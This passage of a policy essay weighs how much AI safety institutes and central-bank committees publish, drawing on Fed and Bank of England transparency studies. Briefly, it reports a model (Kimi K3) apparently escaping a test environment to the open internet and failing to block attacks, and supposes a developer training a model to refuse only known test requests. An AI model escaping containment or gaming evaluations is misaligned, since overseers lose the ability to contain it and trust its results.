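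Publishing before the download date was sensible because it gave defenders a few days to prepare. The testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Waiting for a fix would have gained nothing, since a developer can't repair the safeguards in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

By then, even this kind of publication was an exception. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new presidential order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause wasn't total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared six weeks later, but in November ABC News reported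 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Objections came from both parties. Budd asked that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and argued that its work on security holes in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, a subject requested in the Action Plan. Khanna (2026) also asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports.

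The security argument only partly explains this. It is a good reason to withhold the details of a successful attack, but a poor reason to withhold results on whether a chatbot repeats a foreign government's propaganda, since nobody could use those results to break into a system.

The rules of American testing have also become harder to see. Within a week of announcing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite its agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

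### The European scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, whereas Britain and America rely on companies' goodwill. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel to help with the evaluation.

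The panel can also, on its own initiative, send the Commission a *qualified alert* if it believes that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert sets out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Act itself does not require anyone to publish it. Panel members must keep confidential what they learn in their work, and each must make a public declaration of interests. The Advisory Forum, which includes companies and campaigners, must publish a yearly report on its activities.

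If the panel warned the Commission about Larch, the public could look up whether any of the panel's members had ties to Larch, but might never see the figure of 14 in 40. The Act makes it easier to check the advisers than their advice. Over the last two years, the British institute has done the reverse, publishing results but saying little about the individuals behind them.

A legal power to demand companies' secrets usually comes with a duty to keep them. The European Commission can compel access to models, so a company can't punish it for publishing by withholding the next one, but the law also gives it a duty of confidentiality. Companies would fight compulsory access much harder if the Commission could publish whatever it found.

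### Advice written to be read by everyone

The International AI Safety Report avoids most of these difficulties because it is written for publication from the start. It came out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel of representatives from the countries that had attended. The institute provides his support staff. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

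The report summarises existing research instead of producing new findings, as the UK government specified in its terms, so there is little to remove. It doesn't rely on companies lending their models, so they have no access to withdraw. Its writers know that governments, journalists and rivals will all read the same text, and they can say openly that experts disagree, as they did in the interim edition about how fast AI would progress.

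The International AI Safety Report can be out of date by the time it is published. Writing on the January 2025 edition ended in early December 2024. OpenAI then announced strikingly good test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note at the front telling readers about the new evidence. In October 2025 his group started issuing shorter updates between editions. A minister could not use the report to decide whether to ask Larch for a delay in five weeks' time.

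The international report also depends on what others publish, because it summarises published research and gets weaker when institutes release less. The American centre's silence means that readers lose the centre's own reports and that the international report has less to summarise. The international report can be fully public because others have already done the secret part of the work and decided what to release, so it does not prove that advice on AI in general can be fully public.

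### Should the institutes publish full results?

Others besides senators and congressmen want more information. The Federation of American Scientists objects to taking AI on institutional faith, and the same objection applies to a government's tests of AI. Someone who reads that a model "improved significantly" at hacking has to trust the testers to know what counts as significant. If the testers published the tasks, the number of attempts and the settings, other researchers could judge for themselves.

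Kimi K3 is an example of what outside researchers can add to official testing. In August, according to Khanna, a researcher reported that the model had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The two governments' assessment doesn't mention such behaviour. The researcher may have caught something the official testers missed, but could do so only because the model was available to outsiders.

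The British institute has given three reasons for holding results back, some better than others. Protecting its methods is a stronger reason than it may look. If Larch knew the exact requests that the testers planned to use, it could train its model to refuse only those requests. The model would then pass without making the water company any safer. Teachers keep exam papers secret for the same reason. This doesn't justify permanent secrecy, because an institute can publish old tests once it stops using them. It can also mix secret tests with public ones, as the British and Americans did for Kimi K3. Their tests included a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, which anyone with access to the model can repeat.

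Security justifies withholding the wording of an attack, but not its success rate once the developer has fixed the problem. Biologists have had a similar argument about how much detail to publish about dangerous experiments.

Of the reasons for withholding information, protecting proprietary information needs the most scrutiny. It clearly covers how Larch built its model, but it shouldn't cover the fact that the safeguards failed in 14 of 40 attempts, which shows how safe the product is without revealing how to make it. The AI Safety Institute didn't say what it counted as proprietary, and it has an incentive to define the term broadly because companies can withdraw their cooperation.

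A reasonable minimum would be for an institute to publish the name of every released model it tests, the kinds of tests it ran, the number of attempts and the success rate. It would also say what it left out and on which of the three grounds. This information wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would let readers notice when an institute had tested a model and published nothing, which they often can't do now.

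### Mythos 5.1 and the loss of access

The usual objection to such a rule is that companies would stop lending their models, and Britain can't compel them to continue. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, as Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September 2026. People in Britain began to fear that only the US government would get to examine the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

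The explanation came two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day. Seventeen days later, on 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The gap for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted longer, at least 33 days from the first reports.

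There are grounds to suspect that the institute lost access because it publishes. It had published results on a named Anthropic model in April, and its tests had led to an embarrassing incident with another in July. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request to the companies came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Gizmodo, the head of that office, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing in June. If he thinks US testers publish too much, he may well think the same of the UK institute.

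But the rest of the evidence suggests that publishing was not the reason for the exclusion. A senior official told Politico that the Americans wanted to go first "because they're American companies", so that they could secure American systems before partners saw the models. That matches the order Trump had signed in June, which, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, asked developers to give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners. Anthropic had also said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so foreign bodies that publish nothing were shut out along with one that publishes a good deal.

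The timing is also evidence against the idea that the institute lost access because of what it published. It was still testing Anthropic's models in July, three months after the April results. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when access returned, Narayan credited close work with the Americans and a recent summit that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives. Nobody reported a promise to publish less. Eleven days after access returned, the institute published its long analysis of what Mythos 5 had done wrong, which would have been reckless if publishing had just lost it a month of access.

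This evidence isn't conclusive, because officials don't always give their real reasons and a quiet understanding about future reports would be hard to detect. If the institute had agreed to let Washington review drafts, for instance, the public would see only slightly blander reports. Still, publication probably had little or nothing to do with the dispute, since nationality explains nearly all of it.

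The American centre gets to see models first because its own government asks for them. It has stopped publishing, but it would very likely still get them first if it published every week. The British institute's publishing doesn't seem to have reduced its influence with ministers at home. Transformer judged that it had more influence across government than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. The British institute's larger budget and close ties to the Prime Minister's office are enough to explain that difference, so it shouldn't be credited to publishing.

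Companies may even have a reason to prefer a tester that publishes. When Anthropic or OpenAI lists the British institute's findings in a system card, it benefits from the institute's reputation, which depends partly on people being able to read its work. That reason holds only while companies can tolerate the published results. The institute hasn't yet had to tell the public that a company was about to release a model with a serious weakness it refused to fix, so nobody knows how much bad publicity companies will put up with.

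The dispute showed how little Britain could do alone. Asked whether the October arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country which relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Withholding results to please developers is therefore a poor way for an institute to protect its access to models. The public loses information it could use, and a decision in Washington that has nothing to do with publishing can still end that access.

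## The Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts after 1993

The best evidence on whether publicity makes experts less candid comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. Until October 1993, its members believed that nobody outside would ever read what they said in meetings. After that, they expected the public to read nearly everything they said in meetings from then on, after a five-year delay. Researchers can compare the two periods because transcripts survive from both.

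The Federal Open Market Committee belongs to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It has 19 seats, seven for governors in Washington and 12 for the presidents of regional banks. All 19 speak at its eight meetings a year, but only 12 can vote at any one time. Alan Greenspan chaired it from 1987 to 2006.

### The forgotten transcripts

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the change came about. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over old tapes, but they first typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and kept a copy in the archives without telling the members.

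In 1993 Henry B. Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to be more open. In a conference call on 15 October, while preparing for a congressional hearing, most members of the Fed's policy committee learned that the transcripts existed. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag. It didn't formally commit to publishing future ones until February 1995, but from November 1993 members more or less assumed that it would.

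Economists call this a natural experiment because events suddenly changed one condition, as a researcher might have done on purpose. The committee hadn't chosen openness, so a new enthusiasm for it is unlikely to explain any change in how members spoke. Four members had found out about the transcripts earlier in 1993 or before. When Hansen and colleagues left them out, the measured effects mostly got larger.

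Greenspan had given Congress predictions that were specific enough for others to test. He said that members tested ideas on each other and dropped many of them, and that they couldn't do this if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would start settling matters one to one beforehand and use the meeting to announce what they had agreed.

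### Why an adviser might hide a warning

The transcripts come out five years after each meeting, too late to have much effect on how markets react to it, but they can still affect what people think of the speakers. Economists call this kind of motive *career concerns*: an adviser wants to look competent to outsiders who may affect later jobs or standing. In theory, career concerns can make publicity helpful or harmful. Advisers who know they will be observed may prepare better, which is the *discipline effect*, but they may also dissent less, which is the *conformity effect*.

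An audience gives people an obvious reason to prepare better. It can also give an honest, capable adviser a less obvious reason to suppress a warning, which the small example below illustrates with invented numbers. The example is in the spirit of a 2005 paper by Andrea Prat, who was later one of the three economists behind the Fed study.

Suppose that an AI model is safe with probability 0.8. Half of all advisers are experts who are always right, and the other half are right 70% of the time. No adviser knows which kind they are. Now imagine 1,000 advisers, each looking at a different model:

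| | 200 dangerous models | 800 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 experts | 100 see danger | 400 see none |
| 500 others | 70 see danger, 30 miss it | 120 see danger that isn't there, 280 see none |

An adviser who sees signs of danger could be any of 290 people (100 + 70 + 120). The model is dangerous in 170 of those cases, so the adviser should put the chance of danger at 59% and warn the minister.

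But outsiders see only the advice and assume that it is honest. Of the 290 advisers who would warn, 100 are experts, so outsiders give an adviser who warns a 0.34 chance of being an expert. Of the 710 who would reassure, 400 are experts, so an adviser who reassures gets a 0.56 chance. Before giving advice, every adviser had a 0.5 chance. A warning therefore damages the adviser's reputation and reassurance improves it, because most models are safe and less able advisers raise more false alarms.

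The incentive reverses if outsiders also learn whether the model was dangerous, and an adviser who has seen signs of danger then does better for their career by honestly warning of it. Experts are never wrong, so an adviser's chance of being an expert falls to zero if the advice was wrong and is 0.59 if it was right, because experts give 100 of the 170 correct warnings and 400 of the 680 correct reassurances. After signs of danger, a warning will be right with probability 0.59, so the adviser's expected chance of being an expert is 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.34. Reassurance will be right only if the signs were misleading, which has a probability of 120 in 290, or 0.41, so the expected chance is 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.24.

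Prat's general result is similar. According to the summary in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), a person who relies on an expert always gains from seeing the consequences of the expert's actions but may lose from seeing the actions themselves.

Observers could learn to distrust reassurance, but only up to a point. If every adviser always reassured, observers would learn nothing from it, and it would leave the adviser at 0.5. That is still better than the 0.34 for an adviser who warns, if observers kept judging the occasional warning as before.

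If a minister acts on a warning about an AI model and the company repairs it, nobody may ever learn whether the model would have done harm. The chance that the adviser who gave the warning is judged an expert then stays at 0.34. An adviser who gives reassurance risks exposure only if the model goes on to do visible harm. Suppose half of dangerous models do so. An adviser who has seen danger but reassures the minister will then escape exposure in 205 of 290 cases. Experts give 400 of the 695 reassurances that no visible harm contradicts, a share of 0.58. The adviser's expected chance of being judged an expert is therefore 0.71 × 0.58, or 0.41, so false reassurance is again better for the adviser's career. Warning is better only if at least about seven in ten dangerous models cause visible harm.

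The example also suggests that a publication lag, besides making advisers less nervous, lets readers compare advice with what happened. Readers of a Fed transcript released after five years know whether a predicted recession came, and advisers benefit from honesty when readers can see both the advice and the outcome. Someone who reads a warning the day after an adviser gives it has only the advice to go on.

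In a committee, outsiders can also compare the members. Swank and colleagues point out that experts who all see the truth will agree, so disagreement suggests that somebody is less able. Members who want to look competent therefore have a reason to agree in public. This argument depends on members being unsure of their own ability, as newcomers usually are. Hansen and colleagues note that in other theories, people who know their own ability take unusual positions to look clever.

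### Dissent before and after

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. She recorded whether each member who spoke on policy accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one. Most of the disagreement doesn't show up in the votes, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. Meade (2005) compared this with a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 9% of official decisions but in 40% of the votes they took in private conference.

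Meade and Stasavage (2008) used her records in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* and found that members became less willing to disagree once they knew about the transcripts. In a 2004 version, they reported the same result for members' views on the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

Swank and colleagues used the same records to compare the 32 meetings before 1993 with the 32 after it, leaving out 1993 itself because it is hard to say who knew what that year. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposal 48 times out of 325 (about 15%) in the earlier period and 27 times out of 320 (about 8%) in the later one. Governors' objections fell from 17 to 5, and regional presidents' from 31 to 22. Dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13.

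The 44% fall is from one and a half objections per meeting to a little under one. With numbers this small, a few people can make a large difference. Gardner and Woolley, two political scientists who ran their own study of the transcripts, counter that new appointments brought in more moderate members over these years and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement.

Easier decisions seem unlikely to explain the drop in dissent, because members had, if anything, more to argue about in the later period. The committee changed its main interest rate ten times in that period, compared with five in the earlier one. Seven of the ten changes were increases, some of which annoyed the Clinton administration.

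Meade and Stasavage also wrote in a VoxEU article that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions had been common before 1993, and that members had since relied more on prepared statements. They suspected that this reduced real deliberation.

### More numbers and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as costs, which earlier researchers had mostly not done. They used the same years, 1989 to 1997, and focused on the 19 people who were members when the news came out, so that new appointments couldn't explain the results.

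They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members took turns describing the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed what to do and the others responded. The economic discussion should best show whether publicity encourages preparation, and the policy discussion should show whether it discourages disagreement, since members there were responding to a powerful chairman.

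After the change, members cited 53% more numbers in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, they read out longer speeches that cited more numbers, and they talked to each other less. They spoke about 30% more words, but asked 29% fewer questions and each made about one fewer statement per meeting.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these comparisons. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, and deleting a short interjection removes a statement or a question from the record. The economy also changed. Central bankers everywhere may have become more technical in those years, partly because of an influential 1993 paper that offered a formula for setting interest rates.

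To separate the effect of publication from those of editing and economic conditions, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Editing and economic conditions should affect both groups alike, but career concerns should affect newcomers more because they have more reputation still to make. The researchers measured newcomers' changes relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. In the economic discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose by an extra 48% of the earlier average, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, their questions fell by an extra 52%, they kept to fewer topics, and they became less likely to use language associated with disagreeing with Greenspan. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost all of these differences disappeared, so a long-running trend is an unlikely cause.

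So newcomers prepared more for the part of the meeting they could plan for, and were more cautious in the part where they had to react. The evidence for better preparation is stronger than the evidence for caution. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record of spoken dissent instead of their language-based measure, newcomers did not differ significantly from veterans, though the result was in the same direction.

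To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. A computer program sorted the members' words into topics, such as inflation or the banking system. A member counted as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later spoke about the same topics. After 1993, newcomers' influence grew relative to veterans', including their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

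That conclusion is tentative, because a member who plays safe and sticks to what everyone is discussing will also tend to match what everyone discusses six weeks later, and would score well on this measure without persuading anyone. This is less of a problem for influence within a single meeting, where the newcomers brought in a wider range of topics and colleagues still took them up. But the evidence that they swayed Greenspan within a meeting is thin. Members can also discuss the right topics and still reach the wrong decision, and Hansen and colleagues say their results don't show that American monetary policy improved.

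### A rise that began too early

Gardner and Woolley studied a longer period, covering every meeting from 1978 to 2007. They listed words and phrases that people use when they give reasons, and counted the sentences that contained at least one. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it.

The rise in reasoning between those two figures began around August 1987, when Greenspan became chair. That was six years before anyone had heard of the transcripts, so publicity did not start it. Once Gardner and Woolley controlled for the chair, economic conditions and several other factors, publication had no significant effect on reasoning. Members did speak more formally at first, with fewer contractions such as "don't", but that mostly wore off.

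This is good evidence against Greenspan's gloomiest forecast, that publication would leave the meetings "nearly unproductive", but weaker evidence about candour. A member who doubts the chairman's proposal can keep quiet about those doubts and still give a well-reasoned speech in its favour. The word count will include that reasoning but can't show that the member withheld doubts.

Any before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time. If a government started publishing its AI advice in the same month that it appointed a new head of its safety institute, any change in the advice might be due to the new head.

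### Arguments that move elsewhere

Greenspan also predicted that the real discussion would move out of the recorded meeting. In a theory set out by Swank and colleagues, members who care about their reputations want to hide disagreement from the public. They can argue in a formal meeting if it is private and present a united front afterwards, but if it is public, they will want to meet beforehand, without a record, to settle their differences.

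Publishing the transcript of the formal meeting achieves nothing if everyone attends the earlier meeting, because the formal one is then staged. If only some attend, the public learns something about how they differ from those who didn't. But the people at the earlier meeting may settle on a position without hearing what the others know. In most versions of the model, this leads to worse decisions than full secrecy would.

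Secrecy also has a drawback in the model. If everyone knows that a committee is wary of change, a decision to change suggests that all its members saw the same strong evidence, which makes them look competent. A private committee can exploit this by making a bold change even when its members are divided, because outsiders see only the decision.

Some evidence suggests that Fed officials did hold private discussions before committee meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in his memoirs that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one before each committee meeting. Greenspan later held these discussions at the governors' own Monday meeting, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer called the exchanges there "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared speeches. This fits the raw counts, since spoken dissent fell by 71% among governors, who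 could argue in private, but by only 29% among presidents.

But Meyer arrived after the change, so he can't say whether Greenspan had made the same visits in 1990. A chairman who wants to win votes has good reason to talk to colleagues beforehand, whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. Private meetings also can't explain everything, because when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, their main results got stronger. The regional presidents must have changed how they spoke for some other reason.

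If the argument did move to Monday, Greenspan still heard it, but the presidents, who might have had something to add, did not.

### Did the advice get better?

All the studies so far measured how members talked. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, January 2026) examined whether members' recommendations were right, using 5,570 recommendations from 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008.

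The researchers built a mathematical model of how a member decides what to recommend. In the model, each member has some private information about the economy, which may be good or poor. Members also differ in whether they worry more about inflation or unemployment, and in how much they care about looking like experts. The researchers estimated these quantities from how members behaved before and after 1993, then calculated what the same people would have recommended if the meetings had been open or secret throughout.

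Openness made correct recommendations more likely in recessions but less likely in booms. Over the whole period, openness was better for someone who minds both kinds of mistake equally.

Iaryczower and colleagues found some of the distortions that other economists had worried about, but these were smaller than the benefit of members hiding their biases. When meetings are private, a member who always fears inflation can recommend high interest rates every time. If outsiders will read the record, that habit looks like prejudice, since an expert would follow the evidence. So the member moderates their recommendations, and so does a colleague who leans the other way. Losing some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 may therefore have done little harm.

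Because of this mechanism, it matters whom the members want to impress. Once they knew the transcripts would be published, the regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions. The typical president recommended slightly higher interest rates than Greenspan when regional unemployment was about three points below the national rate, and slightly lower ones when it was about three points above. There was no such pattern under secrecy. The presidents seem to have had readers at home in mind, and Iaryczower and colleagues calculate that this made their recommendations less accurate. Similarly, an AI adviser who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to impress it, and the company may not reward impartiality.

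Nobody has a list of the "correct" interest rates for 1970 to 2008, so the researchers infer whether each meeting called for higher or lower rates from economic forecasts and the members' own recommendations. If nearly everyone made the same mistake, the model could count it as a success. This matters because a committee whose members had stopped disagreeing might be more likely to make shared mistakes.

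A government would also want to know which mistakes openness prevents, as well as how many. The Fed's openness helped in recessions but hurt in booms. A safety adviser can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and most people would say missing a serious danger is worse. If publication made advisers more accurate on average but more likely to miss the rare dangerous model, it could still do more harm than good.

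### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Meade and Stasavage counted objections and found fewer after publication, while Gardner and Woolley counted the reasons members gave and found no lasting change. Both can be right, because members can object less and still explain themselves as much as before. Iaryczower and colleagues can also be right that recommendations improved while objections became rarer, if many of the objections that disappeared had come from bias.

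Summaries of this research differ. Woolley and Gardner say that publication did no lasting harm to deliberation, but *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, a paper from Sweden's central bank, lists their article among studies that tend to support the conformity effect.

Hansen and colleagues think their results suggest that the regional presidents responded more to career concerns than the governors did, but Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president. They also find that after the change, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points from 29%, while the presidents' rate fell by at most about four.

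Private meetings might reconcile these findings. If governors argued with Greenspan on Monday and agreed with him on Tuesday, their recorded disagreement would fall sharply even if they cared no more about their reputations than anyone else. The model of Iaryczower and colleagues doesn't include the Monday meetings, so the whole fall would appear in its results as an effect of reputation. Nobody can check this explanation directly because no one kept transcripts of the Monday meetings.

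Their model also leaves out preparation, on the grounds that members have large staffs to do the work. Hansen and colleagues found that members did prepare more, or at least brought more figures. If members did prepare more, the model may understate the benefits of openness.

There is fairly strong evidence that members began arriving better prepared and having fewer spontaneous exchanges. The evidence that publicity reduced open disagreement with the chairman is moderately strong. The evidence on whether the committee's decisions got better or worse is weak, though the most ambitious study found that they got better. None of the evidence supports the fear that publishing transcripts after five years ruins a committee.

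### Rate-setters and advisers

In Greenspan's time, members of the committee that sets interest rates were more like AI safety advisers, who decide nothing, than their role suggests. Hansen and colleagues write that the committee operated "rather like an advisory committee", with Greenspan making the decisions. Members could argue with him, but rarely if ever got a policy he didn't want. Meyer wrote that unless you could sway the chairman, your view "was not going to prevail". A regional president who spoke against Greenspan's proposal was in much the same position as one of the two doubters in the Larch example.

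The Fed chairman could not exclude people who annoyed him, because governors serve terms of up to 14 years and regional presidents have renewable five-year terms and a guaranteed seat at the meetings. A minister can drop an AI adviser far more easily. The Fed's experience therefore provides some evidence about candour, but almost none about whether publishing advice reduces an adviser's influence. It also provides no evidence about whether publication makes companies less willing to lend their models or helps attackers.

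Advisers outside the Fed may also find it easier to keep their discussions off the record. The Fed's committee meets on a fixed timetable and has traditionally taken its formal meetings seriously, but some of its discussion still took place elsewhere. If seven colleagues in a safety institute learned that a transcript of their discussion would be published, they could have the same conversation over lunch.

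The five-year lag is the hardest part of the Fed's policy to apply to AI advice. Interest rates affect the economy within a year or two, so by the time a transcript appears, readers can judge who was right. In AI, a transcript released after five years would come far too late to affect any decision about the model it discussed. A shorter lag would be more useful to the public, but the Fed studies can't show how it would affect candour, because the Fed never tried one in this period. Releasing transcripts the next day would probably have effects at least as large as those the studies found.

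The Fed evidence is most useful for deciding which parts of a discussion to publish. Publicity improved the parts members could prepare but harmed those where they had to think aloud. Hansen and colleagues conclude that a central bank should publish the prepared statements and keep the free-flowing debate private, citing the Bank of England, which does roughly this. In the Larch case, that would mean asking each of the seven staff to write an assessment before the meeting, for later publication, and leaving the discussion that follows unrecorded. The two doubters would then have to commit to a view in writing before they knew what the head of the institute thought.

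## The Bank of England's minutes and delayed transcripts

At each Bank of England interest-rate meeting, members first argue freely without being recorded, then explain and cast their votes in sessions whose transcripts the Bank publishes eight years later. The Bank chose this arrangement after commissioning a review of how openness affects discussion, whereas the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts without having planned to.

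The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members: five Bank officials and four outsiders whom the finance minister appoints. Each has one vote and answers to Parliament for how they use it. They are less like advisers than Greenspan's colleagues were, because they can outvote their chairman, the Governor, and did so nine times between 1997 and 2014.

### Why Warsh split the meeting

Until 2014, staff recorded the whole meeting as a back-up for writing the minutes and deleted the recording once the minutes were published. Conway's *The Bank of England needs to conquer its addiction to secrecy* reports that there were gasps in the room when a Bank official told MPs about this. The Bank then asked Kevin Warsh, who had sat on the American rate-setting committee from 2006 to 2011, whether it should keep recordings and publish transcripts.

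Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, contrasted two days of the Committee's meetings. On Wednesday afternoon, about fifteen people sat in a small room, and the members tried out explanations for puzzling economic data, interrupted each other and dropped ideas that didn't hold up. By Thursday morning, most members had written a statement. Each spoke for five to ten minutes, defending a decision they had already made, and the Governor spoke last. Warsh called Wednesday's discussion *inquiry* and Thursday's *advocacy*, terms he took from research on how companies make decisions.

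Like the economists who studied the Fed, he thought publication would do more damage to thinking aloud than to prepared speeches, so he recommended that the Bank transcribe the decision day and stop recording the deliberation day.

Warsh disclosed a weakness in his evidence. The Governor opened the meetings by reminding members that Warsh would listen to the recordings, so they knew he would hear the frank exchanges he admired. Members may have been on their best behaviour, or one discreet listener may not have bothered them. Either way, the recordings don't show how they would have behaved if they had expected the public to read a transcript.

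### Why eight years

Warsh suggested a lag of five to ten years. He wanted members to change their minds when the facts changed, and feared they would cling to old positions if their earlier words were published too soon. Readers also need time to see who was right. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average, and cycles in lending and asset prices about thirteen.

The Bank settled on an eight-year delay for publishing transcripts. At the press conference transcribed in the Bank of England's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014), a reporter asked whether the eight years had anything to do with the Governor's maximum term. The Governor, Mark Carney, confirmed that his term was eight years, but said the aim was a delay long enough not to constrain members and short enough for the record to still be relevant.

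Outside members can serve for six years at most, so they will have left before the Bank publishes their transcripts, unless it has given them another job. The transcripts can damage their reputations but can't affect their reappointment. Carney left almost four years before the first transcripts appeared. This accountability is rather weak, and most of the Bank's other accountability comes from what it publishes sooner.

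### What comes out and when

Warsh had proposed a short explanation of each decision on the day. The Bank of England (2014) went further and said that from August 2015 it would publish the full minutes with the decision, instead of two weeks later. To give staff time to write them, it moved the deliberation to the previous week and split the decision day into a policy discussion and a vote. The sequence now looks like this:

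| Stage | What the Bank keeps | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing, Wednesday of the week before | Slides, forecasts and other key papers | The papers, after eight years |
| Deliberation, the next day | Notes for the minutes, no recording | A summary in the minutes, without names |
| Policy discussion on Monday, vote on Wednesday | A recording and a transcript | Votes and reasons by name on Thursday; the transcript after eight years |

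The Bank no longer records the deliberation, so it has no recording to destroy. Carney said it would keep the audio of the decision meetings and release it after 20 years, because historians had told Warsh they wanted to hear the emphasis in people's voices.

The Bank of England published the first transcripts, covering March to December 2015, in January 2024 (*2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation*, 2024). It has since released those for 2017. Transcripts showing exactly how members argued for their votes in 2020, when the pandemic began, will not be available until about 2029.

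Some economists disliked the simultaneous release. The World Economic Forum's *How can we improve central bank transparency?* (2015) criticised the Bank for replacing a "drip feed" of documents with a "deluge". The timetable also requires staff to draft much of the minutes before members vote, which could make it awkward for members to change their minds late. But under the old system, members spent two weeks avoiding questions about their votes, and the public had to discuss each decision without knowing the reasons for it.

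### Putting names to reasons

For years the minutes recorded how each member voted but didn't attribute reasons to members by name. Instead, they grouped opinions using phrases such as "for some members". This changed on 6 November 2025, when the minutes included a paragraph from each of the nine members. The members had voted 5–4 to keep rates at 4%, and Reuters could list each one's reasoning the same day.

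Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, had said the change would give members space to explain their own views. It was part of a wider overhaul of the Bank's communications, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of England holds interest rates at 4%* (2025), and followed heavy criticism of the Bank's forecasts and messages after inflation passed 10% in 2022. The Bank was also giving less prominence to its single central forecast, as MNI's *BOE Watch* noted. The two changes are connected, because nine people who expect different things can't all explain their votes with the same forecast. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* reported that the new paragraphs revealed disagreement about that forecast.

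Market analysts immediately found the names useful. Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, concluded from the paragraphs that Andrew Bailey, by then the Governor, was the only member who had not found the decision clear-cut. Davis thought the other eight would probably vote the same way in December, so the next decision would depend on what persuaded Bailey. This would have been hard to work out from the old minutes.

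These assessments came within days, too early to show whether members write less frankly under their own names. The change does remove some of the protection that Warsh wanted the delay to provide, because a member who publishes reasons in November must explain any change of mind in December. Bailey's paragraph suggests a way to make this easier. He said he wanted to confirm that the slowdown in inflation would last before he supported a cut. Members who name the evidence they are waiting for can change position without embarrassment when it arrives. AI safety advisers could likewise end each written judgment with the test result that would change their mind.

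### Why the European Central Bank leaves names out

Since 2015, the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has published an account of each rate-setting meeting about four weeks later. The accounts attribute views to "some members" or "a few members" without ever naming them. Warsh noted that the bank's internal minutes stay closed for 30 years.

Its reason is that publication could expose council members to pressure from their own countries. The head of each euro country's central bank sits on the council that sets interest rates, and each has a duty to consider the whole euro area. If Spanish voters could read that their governor had backed higher rates while Spanish unemployment was rising, politicians in Madrid might press the governor to vote differently next time. The American evidence gives this worry some support, since the Fed's regional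 presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions once they expected publication.

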